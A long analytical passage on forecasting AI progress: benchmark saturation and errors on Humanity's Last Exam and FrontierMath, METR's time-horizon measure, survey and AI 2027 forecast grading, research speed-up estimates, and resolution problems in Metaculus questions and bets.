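| January 2025 | o1 | 8% | Full set, no tools |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | Text questions only |
| February 2026 | Leaderboard's top model | About 38% | No tools |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 | 44.7% | No tools |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

The first two rows show why people quote different starting points. OpenAI's o3-mini can't read images, so Phan and colleagues tested it only on the text-only questions. A trend that starts at its score of 13.4% therefore compares a score on part of the test with later scores on the whole test.

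The last row is harder to interpret because the 74.2%, which Anthropic reported in its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, is a score with tools. A model that can search the web may find an obscure fact about hummingbirds that it never learned, and running code can help with calculations, as it did on MATH. The record rose by almost 30 points between April and November, but a forecaster can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the tools.

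The makers had tried to make web search less useful on the test. Scale AI says its staff used models with web search to flag questions, checked those by hand, removed any that were easy to find online, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. The test shrank from 3,000 questions in an early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* to 2,700 in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* and then to 2,500. This step again screened questions against models, this time models with tools, and it also lowered their starting scores.

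Changes in grading can change scores even when the questions and models stay the same. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, changed how it grades several tests, including this one, and reported slightly higher scores across those tests.

### FrontierMath by tier

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best at launch | Under 2% | |
| December 2024 | o3, tested by OpenAI | About 25% | |
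| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | | 2% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | About 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | 88% (corrected problems) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 98% |

OpenAI's early results and Epoch AI's later scores were measured differently, so the drop in the Tiers 1–3 column in early 2025 does not show that AI got worse at mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains why the results don't match. OpenAI ran o3 itself on 180 problems, possibly with better software and more computing, while Epoch AI's later scores come from 290 problems. Forecasters who answered the 2025 survey on FrontierMath therefore had a very short record to work from, and the most striking score in it was not directly comparable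 with the rest.

Epoch AI also changed its own conditions in November 2025, giving models ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) because they kept running out. It reran only a selection of recent strong models. Technical failures also counted as wrong answers. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts on Tier 4 failed this way, so its 19% score could have been as high as 25%.

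FrontierMath has allowed Python from the start, so scores achieved with code are within the rules. It also allows web search, because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look up papers too. But search sometimes changes what a problem tests. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved a Tier 4 problem no other model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

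A more serious suspicion is that OpenAI's models benefited from leaked answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If the access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the 28, but they did worse. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 and ten of the 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. These samples are small, and the held-out problems may be easier, but the results don't support the idea that leaked answers produced the records.

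### Wrong answers and HLE-Diamond

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question stays in. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example have wrong official answers that no model matches. All 50 pass five filters, while only about 285 of the other 950 do. The error rate rises from 5% to about 15% before human review.

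Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam caught some of these errors but not all. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 investigation by FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, suggested that around 30% of the answers to chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Phan and colleagues themselves estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers on the whole test. Disagreement isn't proof of error, and the two figures cover different sets of questions. But if the dissenting experts were always right, the highest legitimate score would be about 85%, and Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% would be much closer to the maximum than it looks.

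Several repairs followed. The makers started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep updating. In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published *HLE-Verified*, an outside attempt to check the questions and fix the faulty ones. They argued that noisy items distort comparisons between models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI then issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists HLE-Diamond as a current test and the original HLE as a legacy test.

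HLE-Diamond replaced the original on that list but is not a harder test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in Artificial Analysis's tests in October 2026. Scores would have fallen back towards zero if its makers had kept only the questions that 2026 models failed, so they can't fairly be accused of moving the target out of reach. A forecaster still has to keep the two benchmarks apart, because plotting 68% and 74.2% on one line would mix two question sets, two models and two sets of rules about tools.

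FrontierMath needed a bigger repair. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. AI systems had become good enough to help check problems that mathematicians had written to be too hard for them. The corrected version, released on June 12, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350. FrontierMath's makers describe no filter on model failure, and a simpler cause of the errors is that very few people can check a research-level problem.

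In its correction of Tier 4, Epoch AI fixed 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If no model could earn credit for any of these 19, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%. Suppose a forecasting question written in March 2026 had asked whether a model would pass 65% on Tier 4 by December. On the old problems, the answer would almost certainly have been no. On the corrected ones, Claude Fable 5 had scored about 88% by mid-June. The record rose from 38% to 88% in three months because both the models and the problems improved, and we can't tell from the two records alone how much each contributed.

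Digital Applied notes that the correction raised all models' scores but left their ranking mostly unchanged. A correction like this is therefore less likely to affect questions about which developer will lead, like the one on Good Judgment Open, than questions about how high the score will be.

### Reading a low launch score

Among FrontierMath Tier 4, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a lower starting score did not make a test last longer, though three tests are too few to establish a rule. Tier 4 went from 2% to 98% in about fourteen months, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it saturated. The corrected tier has 43 problems, so 98% means one wrong answer. Humanity's Last Exam started higher and had reached only 74.2%, with tools, after twenty-two months. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test from late 2023, did not start near zero because guessing among its four options earns 25%. Greg Burnham,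 who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says it took about two years to saturate.

One reason is that a score near zero doesn't show how far short the models fell. They may have been one step from solving most of the problems, or nowhere near. Burnham says it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero", which is a good reason to discount the launch scores of 2024. He thinks it now takes more cleverness to find tasks that models fail, so a low score on a new test may be somewhat more informative than it was. Even benchmark designers misjudge how hard their tasks are for models. His colleague Tom Adamczewski designed MirrorCode to be very hard. It asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but models could already do many of the early tasks before the test came out.

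A launch score is more useful to forecasters if they know how the questions were chosen. If models were used to filter the questions, forecasters need a fresh run of those models on the test, and preferably their score on the questions before any were removed. Separate scores for harder tiers also help. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on FrontierMath's first three tiers and 19% on the fourth, which showed that research-level problems were no longer out of range.

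Scores on Epoch AI's newer test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, start at zero for another reason, because it consists of problems that no one has solved but whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends setting tasks that people can't do either, among other options. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four tries at a problem, and a mathematician must confirm a solution before it counts. The problems were selected because people had failed to solve them, not because models had, so a model's first success can't be explained by bad luck during selection.

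A related set, FrontierMath Erdős, uses open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had recorded solutions to 17 of them. That total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so forecasters tracking AI progress have to count the official model runs separately. In those runs, each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

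## One-year forecasts and METR's time horizon

Forecasts one year ahead have generally been much better than the 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU. At the end of 2024, forecasters had very few FrontierMath results to work from, but their median forecast was within a point of the record a year later. Such forecasts still depend on someone being able to measure the outcome, and in early 2026 METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure the time horizon of the best models.

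### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited the survey's 421 respondents mainly through its monthly newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's review shows that their views were not representative. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, like human extinction.

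The organizers asked for the best year-end score on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
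| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code a model is given and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution, so a model can score above 1.

Epoch AI considered the median forecast close on everything except Cybench. That assessment is now generous for OSWorld, because it relied on a result of 66.3% that the reviewers later corrected to 72.6%, doubling the forecast's error to almost 13 points. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thought other leading models might have scored higher if tested.

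Of the few dozen respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company ran. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that developers competed for high scores and would raise them quickly. They also expected scores to climb fast through the middle of the range, as scores had on other tests. Arguments about developers' incentives therefore led forecasters to predict scores that were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

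### Stale starting scores

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the organizers took several weeks to update the scores they showed to respondents. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the o3 announcement and 275 who answered afterward. The median therefore combines forecasts from people who started from a FrontierMath score of 2% with forecasts from people who could start from 24%.

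The delay affected the rankings too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before o3's announcement. Of the 40 people ahead of him, 33 answered later, so later forecasters were more than twice as likely to beat him. Cotra answered a week before the announcement and still came third. On Planned Obsolescence, she reports that FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which she underestimated progress.

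On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned from the old record of 55% even though o3 had reached about 72%. Using the lower score should have lowered their forecasts, but the median forecast was still too high. The outdated score therefore can't explain the overestimate and probably reduced it.

An outdated baseline did more harm on a question about revenue. The organizers gave the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, about 3.4 times as much, and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI later put the true starting point at about $6.4 billion. The same growth multiple applied to that figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline can explain roughly 40% of the miss.

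Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so one cannot tell from their accuracy whose long-term expectations were better. The AI Futures Project noted that good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest such machines were on track for 2030, the group's median date. That inference holds only if high scores translate into real ability at the rate these respondents assumed. The survey did not test that assumption, and people who agree on next year's FrontierMath score can still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to replace researchers.

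### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project had also published a much more detailed forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how companies might automate AI research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

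In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. The largest shortfall among the benchmarks was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

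The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group first averaged within each subject and then across subjects. A plain average of the 15 gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The group explained its choice, and computing power probably deserves less than half the weight, but the three figures lead to quite different estimated dates for the rest of the scenario.

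An error in a published graph also made the comparison with METR's time horizon ambiguous. AI systems had improved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally displayed, which put them well behind schedule, but at 1.04 times the pace its forecasting model actually implied, which put them on schedule.

The group had no predictions to grade for several newer benchmarks that it considered important, because they did not exist when it wrote the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and some predictions about computing power, and put the pace at roughly 70–90% in August. Expired predictions are a poor guide to the current pace, but removing them also excluded the large SWE-bench Verified miss, so the rise from 65% does not by itself show that AI had caught up with the scenario.

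### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its staff pay skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to complete a set of tasks, and take an average of the successful times. An AI model then attempts each task several times. The researchers fit a curve that predicts how often the model succeeds at tasks of a given length. In one common form, the curve is

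p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, the formula gives an 80% chance on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who need longer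 than someone who already knows the code. METR also warns that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work.

The measure appeals to forecasters because it has no maximum score. When models master the current tasks, METR can in principle add longer ones and continue the trend in the same unit, but in practice new tasks change the trend.

### Same unit, different tasks

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number of tasks taking people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. Progress looked faster because older models' horizons fell while newer models' rose. METR thought the new tasks probably came from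 a slightly different range of difficulty.

METR's doubling times can be used to project the horizon at the end of 2026, starting from Opus 4.5 and allowing 400 days of growth:

| Trend starts in | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 26 hours | 44 hours |
| 2024 | 61 hours | 122 hours |

Changing the tasks doubles the projection in the bottom row but barely changes it in the top row. Changing the starting year has a larger effect, a factor of between three and six, and more testing cannot settle which past years are the best guide to the next one.

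Equal multiples of task length also aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed through this easy range between 2023 and early 2025, which would make the recent trends look steeper than the underlying improvement. But the easy range can't fully explain the steep trends, because progress was also fast on longer tasks. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than five hours with Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every four months.

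ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the human times instead, including cases where people had failed or nobody had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. A forecaster can therefore trust METR's trend more than any single horizon, unless METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether it had.

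### Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra made her forecast on January 14, 2026, two weeks before METR enlarged its task set. She started from the trend since 2019, which gave slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent growth continued. She expected METR to need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon, but decided not to think too hard about how they would change the result.

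On February 20, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. On March 5, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

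The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on individual results. Opus 4.6 solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. When a model fails so few of the longest tasks, there is almost no data to locate the point where its success rate drops below half, and a few lucky runs can move the estimated horizon by many hours. METR acknowledged the problem in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

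Cotra also wondered whether the concept of a time horizon would stop making sense for very long tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but people can split a month-long software project into parts, write down how the parts fit together and work on them separately. If AI agents could do the same, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without much change in ability. She doubted that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project that way might take two months. One of her colleagues proposed measuring tasks by how long they would take a large team rather than one person, but that would change the scale again.

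### The November update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

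If a working week means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, but the result was close to her 80th percentile. If a forecast is well calibrated, results that high or higher should occur about one time in five. Her January median would be nearer to 40 hours than her revised guess was, whether one measures the gap in hours or as a ratio. That could change if METR reports a longer horizon before the year ends. The comparison also assumes that the old and new tasks are equivalent, but Cotra's revision concerned tasks like those in the old set, and METR has since added more open-ended ones.

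Models did badly on the new tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who found none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A forecaster who followed only the old set of tasks, which programs can grade automatically, would have missed this weakness.

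METR's figure in March 2025 was a doubling every seven months, but news reports by Faisal and Newsroom America both say that its original chart showed a doubling about every four. The four-month figure fits METR's later estimates for recent years. A doubling time of 3.6 months is a slight acceleration compared with four months, but compared with seven it means that progress has become almost twice as fast.

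### Asking the same people the same question

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel by repeating questions word for word. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, and the institute also surveys the public. In its first survey, in summer 2025, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which has credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

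Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The participants and the wording were the same both times, so differences in either can't explain the change. Individually, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level.

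The scale can't saturate the way a benchmark can, but it is vague. Two panelists who agree on what AI will do by 2040 can still disagree about whether that resembles electricity or agriculture. A panelist may also come to interpret the levels differently as they get used to AI, even if the wording never changes.

The panel's question about artificial general intelligence has a more careful definition. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute fixed the human standard at 2025 performance, so it will not rise as professionals get better with AI's help. But the forecast is for when more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists, and they could still become stricter later. Most experts expected agreement before 2100,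 with a median date of 2050.

That is more than two decades later than the AI Futures Project's current forecasts. Part of the gap exists because the two groups are predicting different things. A company could automate its own research well before a commercial product outperformed professionals in every office job. The panelists also answered six months before the evidence that most changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

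### From time horizons to research speed-up

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2026 began with METR's time horizon. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model that predicts AI will fully automate coding three to five years later than the group's previous model predicted. To get a date, the forecasters had to choose the time horizon at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones.

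Nobody knows what that horizon is. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and lowered the required horizon from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months. At the time, the group still considered the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

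By August, Lifland and his coauthors thought the approach had "huge weaknesses". They doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to full automation and disagreed about how sharply growth would accelerate. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight.

Their simplest uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and full automation at 20x. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, which puts full automation around May 2028.

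The current uplift was in dispute. A METR study had found between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of 4x. With the same doubling time, starting from 1.2x gives a date in 2029, and starting from 4x gives 2027. An uplift threshold is a less arbitrary endpoint than a time horizon, but forecasters are less sure of the current value.

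The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. The authors acknowledged that they might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Their forecasts changed little when they switched methods, so they probably did not switch to get a more dramatic answer. Still, the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

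### What METR found at Anthropic

The large change came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal evidence to estimate how fast the company was making progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) summarize the result as about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his coauthors calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7.

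Even in the group's most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo had previously given 50% odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. He and all his coauthors now expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

The revision depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If progress was only 1.3 times as fast and AI was responsible for the same share, AI's contribution was about 1.2x, which would have been far less surprising. A result that was very unlikely under a model is evidence against the model, but it is also a reason to check the result. Few people can check this one, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

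The estimate also still relies partly on benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the doubled pace refers partly to Anthropic's gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the index rises faster because developers train harder for the tests in it, the measured acceleration rises too.

A faster pace of research also doesn't settle what happens after full automation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved his dates earlier but changed his view less on whether AI would then improve itself at an ever faster rate. The result is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power already prevents extra research labor from helping much, but computing power could still become the constraint later. Part of the speed-up may have come from progress becoming easier, for example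 through reinforcement learning.

### Better evidence or another yardstick

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizon greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. He compared these extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google had published on AI's performance on their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

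Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a gap in the other direction. On software tasks where success is easy to check, AI's horizon appeared to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected a factor of four. Redwood Research agrees with Naam that horizons on typical company work are shorter than on METR's tasks. The same model can therefore have a horizon of hours on some work and weeks on other work. Naam's ratios show that applying METR's horizon to a whole job could lead to large errors, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

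The best argument for measuring how much AI speeds up research is that it bears more directly on when AI will automate AI research than a model's success rate on self-contained programming tasks does. Speed-up already reflects messy instructions, poor judgment and the time people spend checking AI's work. It also has no upper limit, so it can't saturate.

In February, the AI Futures Project listed uplift, revenue, time horizons and other benchmarks as the evidence it would follow, and warned that time horizons would become harder to measure. In August, it published its objections to relying on time horizons. It changed its method before the November estimate and continued to grade its earlier forecasts, so the change is not an example of moving the goalposts.

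But speed-up is a poor replacement for a benchmark for scoring forecasts. The historical record is short, and people keep revising it. In February the group found that speed-up was running behind the AI 2027 schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. In a controlled METR trial, the AI tools of that period slowed developers down, while staff report large gains in surveys. A forecaster who predicts "2x" without naming the method could later claim to be right on one kind of evidence while being wrong on the other.

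Revenue is easier to check, and companies can't raise it by training on test questions. But it depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than train models. In the 2025 survey, people who forecast benchmark scores fairly well underestimated revenue by almost half, which was among the survey's worst errors.

The new forecast will also be hard to grade, because it concerns the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones, and companies may never have to make that choice. If 2027 ends with faster research and human scientists still employed, both sides could argue that events had supported them. METR's time horizon has serious faults, but METR publishes its data and code, which let Fithian and ErnestScribbler find some of them. Outsiders can't check a speed-up estimate in the same way while a company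 controls most of the evidence.

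## Bets and questions with criteria fixed in advance

People who expect to disagree about what a result means can agree on criteria before it arrives. They write down what will count and when, and often name a judge, so that neither side can quietly change the standard afterwards. But a written standard is nearly always narrower than the disagreement behind it, so someone can win or lose for reasons that have little to do with who was right.

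### Four tests for one system

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users to predict when a single AI system would be able to do four things:

- Pass the kind of Turing test used to award the Loebner Silver Prize, and do so "reliably". In such a test, judges chat by text with a program and a person and try to tell which is which.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande.
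- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam (600 points in 2016). The system must work from images of the pages and have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialist programs. As worded in Andy Matuschak's online notes, it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while it plays the game.

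By July 2023 the forecast had moved about 25 years earlier than in early 2020, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). Since then it has moved later:

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Around 2051 | About 31 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 |
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 2.0 |
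| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | 2.0 |

In June 2026 the question was still open on Metaculus, with about 1,700 forecasters. Half of the probability lay between November 2026 and March 2032.

Between the last two rows, eight months passed and the forecast moved eight months later. This is partly arithmetic, since someone who gives every month the same chance of success, just under 3%, will always put the median two years away. But forecasters who expect AI to improve should give later months a higher chance, so the date should get closer. Over those same eight months, the record on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from 13% to 88%, though corrections to the problems account for some of that. The most likely explanation is that forecasters had come to think the remaining obstacles came from the question rather than from AI.

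The Winograd part is the easiest to settle, since UNICORN passed 90% on WinoGrande in 2021. The SAT part looks trivial for models that solve research-level problems, except for the limit on training data. Developers train on enormous amounts of web text and rarely disclose it, so a leading model's training data may well include more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari games that includes *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2020, but it trained for far more than 100 hours and can't take an exam.

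No developer has much reason to test one model on all four parts. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet against it, citing the Atari game and the "unified" rule. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it plausible that a general model could learn the game, but that isn't enough to resolve the Metaculus question.

### A retired prize

The Turing test is probably the hardest part of the question. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a blog post from May 2023, describes the contest's finals, in which four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. A program had to fool half of the judges to win silver. The post argues that the Turing test is the only adversarial part of the question, because a judge who finds a weakness can keep probing it. A program can also reveal itself by answering too well, for example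 by giving the exact population of Norway, which few people know.

Chance also affects the result. If the four judges couldn't distinguish a program from a person, each would be guessing, and the program would fool at least two of them with probability 11/16, or about 69%. A perfect imitation would therefore miss silver in nearly a third of contests, which makes it hard to know what passing "reliably" would require.

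The Loebner Prize's organizers dropped the judges in 2019 and then discontinued the prize. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked about the medal itself, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous 33 days after it opened. By then five people had made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. The question on weakly general AI remained usable because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal. Metaculus administrators later interpreted this as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. That interpretation was sensible, but somebody now has to organize such a test or decide that another one is close enough.

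A much older bet avoids this problem by naming the organizer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation counts. Its judges will conduct 24 hours of interviews through instant messaging "as that concept is understood in the year 2001". This rule settles which test counts, but it also means Kurzweil would not win if a program passed only Turing tests arranged by others.

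### Five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a $100 bet about image generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick tended to end up on the astronaut. He expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". A reader, Vitor, thought the mistakes showed that these systems had no internal model of the world. He wrote that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building AI with general human ability.

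Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet on image models. On June 1, 2025, the bettors would give five prompts to the best image model then available, and it would draw ten pictures for each. One prompt described a stained glass image set in a library, where a raven holding a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

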